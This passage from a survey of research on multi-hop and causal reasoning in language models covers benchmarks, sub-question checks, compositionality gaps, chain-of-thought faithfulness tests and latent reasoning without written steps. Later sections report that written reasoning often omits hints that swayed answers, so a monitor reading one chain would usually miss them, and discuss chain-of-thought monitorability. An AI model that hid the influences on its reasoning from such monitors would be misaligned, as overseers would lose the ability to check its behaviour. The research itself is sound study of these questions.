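The discovery scores are evidence that models do more than repeat familiar causal claims, since the models found links that leading models didn't recognise without the text. But finding a stated cause can take just one step. The other two kinds of question are more likely to need several steps, and even the best models did much worse than people on them.

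All three questions use the same text, so differences between texts can't explain the decline. Difficulty finding the evidence explains only a little of it, since pointing out the relevant passages raised accuracy by 2.5 points on intervention questions and 4.6 on counterfactual questions. Unfamiliarity with the format also explains some of the decline, since a few worked examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score from 73.1% to 77.5%.

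In half of its counterfactual errors, Gemini 3 Flash chose an option with claims that the text doesn't support, which the researchers describe as a loss of faithfulness to the text. Some of those claims might be true in the real world, so a model could lose the point by using its medical knowledge. Larger and newer models made fewer errors in total, so the gap between models and people reflects current performance more than a fixed limit.

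### Problems with computable answers

Formal problems don't need a human or a model to judge what caused what. CLadder, which Jin and colleagues introduced in 2023, contains questions about given causal graphs, and their answers can be worked out using probability theory. A model can't recall the answer to a problem with new numbers, but as Yamin and colleagues point out, a wrong answer may reflect poor arithmetic instead of poor causal reasoning.

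Later benchmarks vary how such problems look. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) presents causal tasks in ordinary language, symbols and mathematical form, and in both English and Chinese. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) rewords seven types of problem from that benchmark, adds redundant information to them, or gives too little information to solve them. If a model solves the original problem but fails when only the wording changes, it probably learned to recognise the original wording.

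*CausalDS* (Leban and Saarinen, 2026) generates a new causal model for each problem, along with data and a matching story, so researchers can replace problems that models have already seen. The benchmark also tests whether models can analyse the data with code and decline to answer when appropriate.

### When the whole should equal its parts

Maasch and colleagues check whether a model's answers about a whole causal path agree with its answers about the parts. Suppose a storm (A) can cause a power cut (B), which can close a school (C). One measure of A's effect on C is the probability that C would happen with A and would not happen without it. If A never prevents C, and nothing else distorts the comparison, this is

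effect of A on C = P(C | do(A)) − P(C | do(not A))

Here "do(A)" means making A happen, as opposed to just observing it. Suppose a storm raises the probability of a power cut from 0.1 to 0.9, and a power cut raises the probability of a closure from 0.2 to 0.7. The separate effects are 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If storms affect the school only through power cuts, theory says that the effects multiply:

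effect through B = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

Calculating the effect of A on C directly gives the same result:

- With a storm, the school closes with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65.
- Without a storm, it closes with probability 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.25.
- The difference is 0.40.

The rule fails if A can affect C in another way, for example if the storm blocks the roads to the school. It doesn't apply to the boulder and the hiker either, because the boulder endangers the hiker directly as well as making the hiker duck.

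A model's answers are valid if they match the true value and consistent if they match each other. With a tolerance of 10%, this gives four patterns for the storm example:

| Pattern | Direct answer | Answer through B | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid and consistent | 0.40 | 0.40 | Both are right |
| Valid but inconsistent | 0.37 | 0.43 | Each is close to 0.40, but they are too far apart |
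| Invalid but consistent | 0.80 | 0.80 | Both are wrong in the same way |
| Invalid and inconsistent | 0.70 | 0.20 | Both are wrong and they disagree |

Accuracy would treat the last two patterns alike, although the third at least reflects that the two quantities are equal. But consistency alone is weak evidence of reasoning. A model that answers "yes" to everything is perfectly consistent, because its answers imply that the effects of A on B, B on C and A on C are all 0, and 0 × 0 = 0.

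Maasch and colleagues tested seven models on a puzzle about eight people at a party. Each person is happy if they get enough candies or if certain other guests are happy. They asked the models yes/no questions about the puzzle as given and about what would happen if, for instance, Xinyu were happy regardless of the candies. They used the answers to estimate how much Xinyu's happiness affects Yasmin's. Every causal path from Xinyu to Yasmin passes through Celine and Daphne, so the total effect should equal the product of the effects along the way.

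Only OpenAI's o1 was valid and consistent. None of the other models estimated the total effect to within 10% of the true value. GPT-4o came closest when its prompt included two worked examples. On average, more than 77% of its estimates for parts of the path were accurate, as were more than 95% of the products that the researchers calculated from them. As with Yamin and colleagues' causal graphs, the model did much better when a program joined the links.

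GPT-4o sometimes followed the rules for part of the path and then ignored the rest. The models other than o1 therefore seem to have had trouble completing the inference. o1's success shows that this isn't a limit of language models in general. It is also fairly good evidence of chaining, because the rules were specific to the puzzle and any effect of Xinyu on Yasmin had to pass through the guests in between. But it comes from a single puzzle, and o1 could write out intermediate steps before answering.

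*Better Think Thrice* (2026) uses a related check that needs no answer key to test whether models can carry out interventions and predict counterfactual outcomes. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially in consistency.

### Supplying and choosing the links

Other researchers ask models to provide the causal links themselves. For *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, nine models, including o1 and DeepSeek R1, wrote 16,230 chains connecting 276 causes and effects from climate discussions on Reddit and X. When asked about each link separately, the models accepted most of their own links, but also accepted about half when the cause and effect were swapped.

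The researchers conclude that the models mainly match associated events. The swapped links are weak evidence for this, because some are true in both directions. Warming melts ice, for example, and melting ice causes further warming by exposing a darker surface that absorbs more sunlight. Without knowing how many swapped links are true, nobody can say how many the models should have rejected.

Rewording the question gives better evidence, because "Does X cause Y?" and "Is Y caused by X?" should always get the same answer. On two measures of disagreement that run from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.09 to 0.24 for the original links and 0.25 to 0.51 for the swapped ones. Many judgments were unstable, whatever the right answers were. The researchers ran each test only once, so some of the changes may be random.

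Human judgments weren't a reliable standard either. Ten students assessed 36 of o1's chains, four to a chain. A majority accepted 27 of the chains, but the students' agreement was barely better than chance. All four judges accepted a chain that begins with climate change causing ocean acidification, although carbon dioxide causes both, which makes the link a fork. Most of the models rejected that chain.

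SemEval-2026 Task 12 is a shared task in which models use a set of documents to choose the causes of a news event from four options. Several options can be correct. A complete answer earns 1 point, an incomplete one without errors earns 0.5, and an answer with any wrong option earns 0. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Karafyllis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which scored 0.952.

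The model in that system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, scored 0.904 by itself. The rest of the system's score came from rules that exploit the dataset's structure. For example, some questions contain the same option twice, and the rules make the model treat both copies alike. GPT-5.2 improved from 0.912 to 0.949 with the same rules. The rules therefore removed about half of the remaining errors without improving causal reasoning.

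Karafyllis and colleagues also found that none of 14 models gave exactly the right set of causes for 42 of the 400 development questions. On these questions, the models chose an average of 1.2 options, while the answer key had an average of 2.4. In 18 cases they chose one link of a causal chain and left out others, in 11 they preferred the most recent cause, and in nine they preferred the most dramatic one. The researchers call these shared biases in causal reasoning.

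The task itself may encourage this behaviour. Its description asks for the most direct and plausible cause, which is a reason to leave out earlier links. The scoring also rewards caution. Suppose a model has already chosen one correct option and thinks another is correct with probability q:

expected score if it adds the option = q

expected score if it leaves the option out = 0.5q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.5q

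Adding the option helps only if q is greater than 2/3. A model could recognise a whole chain but do best by naming only the last link, because it is less sure of the earlier ones.

Some answers in the key are debatable. For example, it lists Mark Zuckerberg introducing Meta at Facebook's annual conference as one cause of Facebook changing its name to Meta at that conference, but the two are hard to distinguish. Questions that all 14 models get wrong are also the most likely to have faulty reference answers, as the audit of HotpotQA showed.

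The events include the storming of the US Capitol and the launch of ChatGPT, so models may recall their causes from training. Running the same questions without the documents would show how much of the 0.90 score depends on them.

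## Checks on sub-questions and written reasoning

A model's final answer to a multi-hop question doesn't show the intermediate steps that led to it. Researchers can examine those steps by asking the model about each one separately, or by having it write out its reasoning and then changing the written steps.

### Whole questions and their parts

The Radiohead question splits into two sub-questions: "Who is the singer of Radiohead?" and "When was Thom Yorke born?" Suppose a model answers 100 such questions and, separately, both parts of each one:

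| | Both parts right | At least one part wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole question right | 50 | 20 |
| Whole question wrong | 15 | 15 |

The model's accuracy is 70%, but the four cells suggest different things about how it got there:

- Whole right, parts right: the model may have chained. It may also have known both parts and still used a shortcut for the whole question.
- Whole right, a part wrong: a shortcut or a guess is more likely. A model that gives Yorke's birthday but names the wrong singer probably didn't use his name to find the date.
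- Whole wrong, parts right: the model had the facts but apparently failed to join them.
- Whole wrong, a part wrong: a missing fact may be the only problem, so these questions reveal little about chaining.

Causal tests can use the same comparison. Maasch and colleagues, for example, checked models' estimates for a whole causal path against the models' estimates for its links.

### Right answers with a failed part

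Tang, Ng and Tung (2020), in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, made sub-questions for 1,000 of HotpotQA's bridge questions:

1. A network trained on 400 hand-split examples predicted where to cut each question, and fixed rules turned the pieces into two sub-questions.
2. A program identified the bridge entity, usually by looking for an article title that also appears in the other paragraph. It used this as the answer to the first sub-question and inserted it into the second.
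3. The second sub-question kept the answer to the whole question.
4. People removed questions that needed only one hop or had wrong answers, and corrected faulty sub-questions.

In an example from Tang and colleagues, a system was asked in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. The film is *End of Days* and the answer is 1999. The system answered "1999" but named the film as *True Lies*, so it may have found the year just by matching the band's name.

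They tested three of the leading systems of the time. The figures are percentages of all questions, scored by exact match:

| System | Whole right, parts right | Whole right, a part wrong | Whole wrong, parts right | Whole wrong, a part wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DFGN | 23.0 | 35.1 | 4.9 | 37.0 |
| DecompRC | 31.3 | 31.8 | 3.0 | 33.9 |
| CogQA | 26.7 | 26.5 | 3.6 | 43.2 |

The models got at least one sub-question wrong in 49.8% to 60.4% of the questions they answered correctly. When the scoring also accepted answers that largely overlapped with the reference, the range was 38% to 49%.

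The systems most often failed only the first part, as one would expect if they skipped straight to the last hop. But they also failed the second part of 16% to 30% of the questions they had answered correctly. Skipping the first hop can't explain this, because the second part names the bridge entity and has the same answer as the whole question. The systems were designed for HotpotQA's longer questions, so the unfamiliar wording may have caused these failures. A failed part can therefore indicate a shortcut or just sensitivity to wording.

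Larger models showed similar mismatches. In *GenDec* (2024), GPT-4 answered 30.5% of questions correctly while getting both sub-questions right, and 24.5% correctly while getting at least one wrong, so in 45% of its correct answers it had missed a sub-question. Wu and colleagues' figures for GPT-3.5 on CofCA's two-hop questions imply a share of 57%. Schnitzler and colleagues found that GPT-4 got every sub-question right, which they call "perfect reasoning", in only 38.7% of cases on MoreHopQA.

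Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, repeated the test with Gemma-3-27B after removing every question that the models they tested could answer without one of the needed documents. In English, Gemma got at least one sub-question wrong in only 12% of the questions it answered correctly. Removing questions with known shortcuts probably explains much of the improvement, although Gemma is also far stronger than the 2020 systems.

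The mismatches were more common when the documents and the question were in different languages. When Gemma answered a question in Chinese correctly, it failed only the first part 33% of the time. To find out whether it had used the first document in such cases, Meng and colleagues deleted words from the input and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The first document accounted for at least a third of the two documents' combined effect. A model can therefore fail to name the bridge entity and still use the document that identifies it. However, this doesn't show that the model chained the two steps, because it could have picked up some other cue from that document.

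### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, studied the opposite failure, in which a model gets every part right and the whole wrong. They defined the compositionality gap as

gap = questions with all parts right but the whole wrong / questions with all parts right

In the 100-question example, this is 15 / 65 = 23%. Meng and colleagues instead divide by the number of whole questions answered wrongly, so their figure of up to 18% isn't comparable.

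A shortcut makes the gap smaller because the model can answer the whole question without joining the parts, so a small gap isn't evidence of chaining. The three systems that Tang and colleagues tested had gaps of only 9% to 18%, although they got at least one part wrong in about half of the questions they answered correctly.

Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic topics. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* reports that as model size increased, performance improved faster on single-hop questions than on multi-hop ones, so the gap did not shrink. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) takes this to mean that more powerful models recall more facts but are no better at combining them.

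Later results are more encouraging. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap on four tasks, such as going from a park to its country and then to that country's capital:

| Comparison | Compositionality gap |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters | 74% → 49% |
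| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

The gap shrank as models got larger, though Llama 3's gap was no smaller at 405 billion parameters than at 70 billion. The prompts contained ten input-output examples and no full question, so models also had to work out what the task was. This may have caused some of the failures and made the gaps larger than they would be for ordinary questions.

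Writing out the steps closes most of the gap between recalling facts and combining them. On SOCRATES, Yang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o could recall the individual facts, it combined them 92.8% of the time with written steps and 7.6% of the time without them. Wrong answers can also show where a model stopped. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three small models recalled nearly every fact in 20 two-hop chains but answered only 11 or 12 of the two-hop questions correctly. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

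The gap can also be too large because a model that answers a sub-question correctly once may not know the fact reliably. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) counted a fact as known only if a model gave it consistently when they reworded the question. This excluded 15% to 44% of the cases that would have qualified with a single correct answer, but lowered the failure rate by only 2.5 to 9.8 points, so unreliable knowledge explains only some of the failures.

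With written reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B corrected 23 of 32 failures. But the questions ask models to put historical events in order or pick those that fall within a certain period, which requires several lookups and a comparison rather than a chain of inferences. Of 251 failures the researchers inspected, 28% were really problems of scoring or format.

### Where four-hop chains fail

Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, built a test that shows where along a longer chain models go wrong. It has 967 four-hop questions with an answer for every step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them by extending MuSiQue questions with facts from Wikidata and at least one calculation, and ten trained students checked and corrected them. One question has these steps:

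1. Who wrote *Candida*? Bernard Shaw.
2. What was Shaw's country of citizenship? Ireland.
3. How many different three-member committees can seven candidates form? 35.
4. Which Irish political party was founded 35 years before 1968? Fine Gael.

Step 4 needs the results of steps 2 and 3. Models choose from four options, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 4.1 with written reasoning scored highest, at 76.95%.

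Gu and colleagues grouped the questions by how many of the four parts a model got wrong, then averaged the results across models. When models got all four parts right, they answered about 60% of the whole questions correctly if asked for just the answer, and about 82% if asked to reason step by step. These figures correspond to compositionality gaps of about 40% and 18%, respectively. The benefit of written steps shrank with each part a model got wrong, and disappeared when it got three wrong. Writing out the steps seems to help models combine facts they know, but not to compensate for missing ones.

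The benefit of written reasoning may be larger than measured, because some models reasoned in writing even when told not to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 611 tokens on average when asked for just the answer.

To see how errors spread, the researchers tested each step both with the correct results of the earlier steps and with the model's own results. Without step-by-step reasoning, the error rate on the last step was 28.3% with the correct results and 33.0% with the model's own.

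Errors on the last step come mainly from its difficulty, since most of them occurred even with correct inputs. In the example, the last step involves both a subtraction and a search for a party founded in 1933, which is arguably two steps. Gu and colleagues conclude instead that errors grow along the chain.

The small increase doesn't mean that earlier errors are harmless, because it also depends on how common they are. Let w be the share of questions on which an earlier result is wrong, e the error rate on the last step with correct inputs, and e′ the error rate with wrong ones. If the questions with earlier errors are otherwise no harder, then

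error rate with the model's own results = (1 − w) × e + w × e′

With the rates above, e′ = 28.3% + 4.7% / w. A wrong input would raise the last step's error rate to about 75% if earlier results were wrong on 10% of questions, but to only about 52% if they were wrong on 20%.

### A false premise in the chain

Another way to check a step is to make it impossible. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) contains 700 multi-hop questions, each with a false premise. One asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the men's freestyle 125 kg class at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. The first hop leads to the 2016 Games in Rio, but no Iranian won that class there. The options are three real Iranian wrestlers and "I do not know", the only answer counted as correct.

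A wrong answer can show which part of the question a model missed. A model that skips the first hop might choose Komeil Ghasemi, who won gold in the 120 kg class in 2012, while one that overlooks the weight class might choose Hassan Yazdani, who won gold at 74 kg in Rio.

Claude 3.5 Haiku drafted most of the questions from Wikipedia pages about seven countries. One reviewer selected and edited them, adding a false premise where necessary, and another checked that the premises were false. In February 2025 tests of models that are now old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose "I do not know" for 46% of the questions, Gemini 2.0 Pro for 29%, GPT-4o for 23%, and three smaller models for 5% to 19%.

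The researchers then asked models that chose "I do not know" whether they lacked the knowledge or had noticed a false premise. GPT-4o scored 25% on this follow-up but had chosen "I do not know" on only 23% of questions, so the score is probably a share of those answers, not of all questions. If so, GPT-4o recognised the false premise in only about 6% of all questions, and Claude in about 11%.

MultiHoax is a better test of whether models detect false claims than of whether they chain inferences. A model that has memorized every Olympic champion in the 125 kg class could reject the wrestling question without working out which Games it refers to. Because every question has a false premise, a model that always chose "I do not know" would get a perfect score on the first task. Pairing each question with a version whose premise is true would expose such a model.

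### What a written chain can show

Sub-questions test a model's knowledge of the steps separately from its answer to the whole question. A written chain of thought seems more direct, because it shows the steps that led to a particular answer. But it can be good or bad evidence of this in three different ways:

| Property | What it requires | How to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Each step is true and follows from what came before | Compare the steps with annotated ones |
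| Used | The answer depends on the written steps | Shorten the chain or change a step |
| Complete | The chain mentions everything that influenced the answer | Plant a hint and see whether the chain mentions it |

Researchers often call a chain "faithful" if it reflects how the model reached its answer, but some test whether the model used the chain, while others test whether the chain includes everything that influenced the answer. Both properties are different from correctness. A model can write the right steps to Yorke's birthday after settling on the date, or write the wrong singer's name and then use it to find the wrong date.

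*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises early experiments in which researchers cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted an error into it. The answer often stayed the same, and the paper concludes that the answer did not depend on the written steps.

That may be too strong. A model could use its steps when they are available and rely on memory when they are missing. It could also notice an inserted error and correct it. Suppose a model answering e-CARE's question about the copper block has written that copper carries heat well, and a tester changes this to "copper carries heat badly". If the model still predicts burnt fingers, it may have ignored its written reasoning or rejected the false statement.

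*Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes "silent error corrections", in which a model fixes a mistake internally but leaves it in the written chain. The answer then doesn't depend on the mistaken step, although it may depend on others.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) makes such tests more precise by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate result into the answer, such as adding up scores to get a grade. Researchers can then correct a wrong intermediate result or corrupt a right one and know exactly how the answer should change.

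### Changing a written step

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) applied a similar idea to chains of two to six lookups. Their prompts listed facts about invented words, so a model couldn't answer from memory. The model wrote the result of each step before its answer. The researchers replaced one of these results with another word from the prompt, so that the remaining steps led to a different, known answer. A model that uses its written steps should then give that answer, while one that was merely confused by the change would probably give some other answer.

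Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer after 88.2% of the changes. This is good evidence that the model's written reasoning can determine its answer, although without the change it might also have reached the same answer by another route.

In a second test, the researchers left the text unchanged but replaced the network's internal state at the words that give a step's result. The new state came from a run in which that step had a different result. Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they replaced the state at a random place in the chain.

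Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how much the answer depends on the written steps. But the internal test, which changes the model's internal state, may understate this dependence. The model needs the original fact in the prompt to answer, yet when they changed the internal state at that fact, the model gave the predicted answer only 83% of the time.

In the internal test, Qwen3-4B's result was about the same for chains of every length, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's result fell from 68.4% on two-hop questions to 29.7% on six-hop questions. A weak model's written steps may therefore be a worse guide to its answers when the chain is long. Both models are very small by current standards, and real questions are less regular than the lookups in this test.

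### Hints that the chain doesn't mention

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is complete by adding a hint to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor, its written reasoning left out something that influenced the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test with three small models on three question sets that they describe as multi-hop. They also tried marking the suggested answer with black squares or naming it in the prompt's metadata. With each kind of hint, at least 80% of the chains that led to the hinted answer didn't mention the hint.

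A model can fail this test and still use its written steps. Suppose the context for the Radiohead question includes a second musician, and a hint suggests that musician's birthday as the answer. The model might write that the second musician sings in Radiohead, then use that name to find the date. Its chain would be incorrect and incomplete, but the answer would still depend on it. If a tester changed the name to Thom Yorke, the model would give Yorke's birthday.

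Researchers can estimate how much of a hint's influence passes through the chain. Suppose the model gives the hinted date 10% of the time without the hint and 70% of the time with it. A tester then removes the hint but supplies a chain that the model wrote while the hint was there. If the model now gives the hinted date 50% of the time:

total effect of the hint = 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60

effect through the chain = 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40

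In this example, two-thirds of the hint's effect passes through a chain that may never mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava used this kind of analysis and found that chains could carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning it.

They also took chains that had failed the hint test and replaced them with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%, which shows that those answers had depended on the chain. The answers that stayed the same are harder to interpret, because the model could have copied them from the hint, which was still in the prompt.

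Zaman and Srivastava suggest that many chains omit the hint because they are short summaries of a complicated process. As evidence, they had models write many chains for each question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the other two models. But this measure rises with the number of attempts even if mentions are rare. If each chain has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, a monitor that reads one chain would usually see no mention of it, but the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentions it is 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 89%.

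Extra attempts barely helped with the black squares and the metadata, so models seem to leave out some influences almost every time. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that written chains often diverge from the hidden computations behind an answer, and that nobody should treat them as explanations without further checks. Zaman and Srivastava object to judging chains only by whether they mention a hint, because that test can't distinguish a model that ignores its written steps from one that uses them but leaves something out. They don't claim that all chains are faithful.

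## Chaining inside the network, without written steps

When a model answers a multi-hop question immediately, it produces no written steps to check, so researchers have to rely on its accuracy, on experiments that teach it new facts, and on measurements inside the network.

### Keeping shortcuts out of the questions

Yang and colleagues built the SOCRATES dataset to test latent multi-hop reasoning without shortcuts. They excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. Most companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers searched large public collections of text for documents that mention both. They also removed questions that a model could answer by guessing or from part of a name, as with a university named after its city.

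On the remaining questions, when the best models knew both facts, they combined them about 80% of the time if the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% of the time if it was a year. An overall score, such as GPT-4o's 7.6%, therefore depends largely on the mix of bridge entities in the dataset.

One possible reason is that texts often follow a mention of a country with facts about it, such as its capital or language, but seldom do this for a year. Training would then give models more practice at looking up facts about countries. Some of the 80% could also come from shortcuts, since a model's training data may contain pairs that the public collections don't. Balesni and colleagues consider filtering at this scale too difficult to support strong conclusions about memorisation.

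### Newer models and longer chains

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, combined unrelated facts into questions. One question is which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Few texts would connect Tesla's age at death to radon. Always giving the most common answer to this kind of question would score below 5%.

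Most of the bridges are numbers, which resemble the years that models handled so badly in SOCRATES. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions. Two models from 2025 did better, especially when the prompt included "filler", which here means the numbers from 1 to 300 written out after the question:

| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops | 3 hops, predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
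| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% | 36% |

The last column is based on the rule that a two-hop question requires one join between facts, a three-hop question requires two, and every join succeeds equally often. This rule fits quite well. For four hops it predicts 0.6³ = 22% for Gemini with filler, but every model scored at or near chance. The four-hop questions may be harder for other reasons, or they may need more steps than the network can take before answering.

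Few of the failures occur because the model lacks the facts. Claude Opus 4.5, which did worse than Opus 4 on this test, correctly answered 99.7% of the single steps, and 96.8% of the whole questions when it could reason in writing.

Greenblatt also had models recall and add two numbers, such as uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. When the models instead had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum of two such numbers, accuracy fell to 7.3% and 36.0%, respectively. A network can recall the two numbers at the same time, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. The two versions used slightly different facts, but that probably explains little of such a large drop.

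The Gemini scores are less certain than the Claude ones because nobody outside Google can switch off Gemini's built-in reasoning. Greenblatt started each reply for the model and marked it wrong if any reasoning came back, and puts the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%. The scores also depend on which facts the questions use. On a set of better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

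Later models will probably do better still. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models reason better without written steps when their base model (the model before any further training) predicts text better. Some changes to the network's design also helped. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for the link with text prediction. But a model that predicts text better also tends to know more facts, so this link doesn't show that models have improved at chaining facts together.

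### Teaching models invented facts

Invented facts avoid the problem of not knowing what a model was trained on. If the invented facts are that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in the city of Showing, a model can't have memorised where Russ's spouse was born, and no general pattern favours Showing over the other invented cities.

Balesni and colleagues, whose paper first appeared as *The Two-Hop Curse*, made 693 such pairs of facts and worded every question and answer in 30 ways. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both immediately and step by step, so that the models could practise joining facts. The test used the other 243 pairs, for which the models had seen only the separate facts.

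Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the separate facts. They could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps, but their immediate answers were no better than chance. The two models that allowed a closer check assigned the correct city about the same probability as a city taken from another test question.

The result changed when the facts came from somewhere else:

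| Source of the two facts | Immediate answers |
| --- | --- |
| Both invented, learned from separate documents | Chance |
| Both invented, learned from the same document | Above chance |
| Both invented, given in the prompt with ten other pairs | Above chance |
| One invented, the other known from the original training | About 20% correct |

The same-document result is weak evidence of chaining because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, a document that mentions Russ and then Showing lets the model learn a direct link between them. SOCRATES is designed to exclude this shortcut.

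The last row of the table is much better evidence. Llama 3 8B learned, for example, that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and already knew that Martin Odersky created Scala. No text connects the invented person to Odersky, so a model that reliably names Odersky must have used what it learned about Scala. When the question named the real entity, the model was right about 65% of the time, so it answered roughly 20/65 = 31% of the two-hop questions it had the knowledge to answer.

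### When both facts are in the context

If both facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to recall anything, but it still has to pick out the right pair. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt contains distracting statements.

To study how a network could learn to do better on two-hop problems, researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial examples. It had only three layers, the successive stages through which a network processes its input. For a long time it guessed at random among the possible answers, then it quickly reached 100% accuracy. Three layers are enough for a simple routine in which the first links the two names in each statement, the second uses the name in the question to find the bridge, and the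 third uses the bridge to find the answer.

Larger networks don't necessarily learn such a routine from ordinary text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of networks trained from scratch. When a prompt stated a person's year of birth directly, every network gave it at least 99.1% of the time. When the year could be found only through another person, most were close to guessing. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of their advantage over guessing.

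Current commercial models are much better at chaining facts without written steps. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table of all the possible facts for each hop, which reduced the task to matching words. When Greenblatt repeated the question and tables, the model correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

### Why separately learned facts don't join

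A transformer's layers may store facts in the wrong order for chaining them. Each layer updates every token's hidden state, a long list of numbers, and passes it to the next layer. If the network retrieves the fact that John Lennon performed "Imagine" at layer 20, but stores the name of Lennon's spouse only at layer 10, the first result comes too late for the second lookup.

Suppose the network stores each fact at one random depth. The chance that k facts are in the right order is then 1/k!, which is 1/2 for two hops, 1/6 for three and 1/24 for four. Extra copies raise this chance. If the network stores each of two facts at two random depths, the order is unusable only when both copies of the second fact come before both copies of the first. That has a 1/6 chance of happening, so the network could join the facts 5/6 of the time.

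Storing the facts in the wrong order across layers therefore can't explain a complete failure on two hops. Balesni and colleagues also tested this explanation directly by training only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second facts. The models still couldn't combine them.

Their preferred explanation is that the network represents the bridge in two incompatible ways. It learns to produce the word "Hay" when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, and to respond to "Hay" as input when it learns where Hay was born. Training doesn't force these two internal versions to match. Writing the name down avoids the problem, because the model then reads "Hay" as ordinary input.

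Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found a simple remedy that fits this explanation: adding a zero-hop exercise in which the network receives a bridge entity and returns it. This ties the two versions of the entity together, and in artificial settings it let networks join facts in combinations they hadn't practised. Ordinary text may provide similar practice because it often repeats names. But Lin and colleagues also found signs that modern language models widely memorise shortcuts.

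Practice with the second fact seems to matter most. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), researchers kept training small networks long after the networks had memorised the training questions. The networks eventually learned to join facts but, as Balesni and colleagues note, only in the kinds of examples they had practised. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* similarly reports that networks join facts reliably when the second hop resembles those in training, but fail otherwise. When they fail, the lower layers still find the bridge, but the upper layers can't use it. That would happen if the network hadn't stored the second fact in its upper layers because it had never needed it there.

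This may also explain why Llama could connect an invented person to Odersky through Scala. Llama had been trained on many different texts about Scala before the experiment, so it probably had several ways to look up facts about it, whereas Hay appeared only in the researchers' exercises.

### Reading out the bridge entity

Accuracy can't show where a chain breaks, so researchers also look for the bridge inside the network. A common method, the logit lens, works like this:

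1. Give the model a question, such as one about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine".
2. Record the hidden state where the description of the bridge ends, at the last token of "Imagine".
3. Send this state straight to the network's output stage, which normally reads only the last layer and gives every possible next token a score.
4. Check whether "John Lennon" is near the top of the list.
5. Repeat this for the other layers to see where the name first appears.

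In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran and colleagues used related methods and found that networks usually work out the bridge in early layers and begin the second lookup in later ones. According to Balesni and colleagues' summary, the later layers often failed to use the bridge even when the first hop had succeeded.

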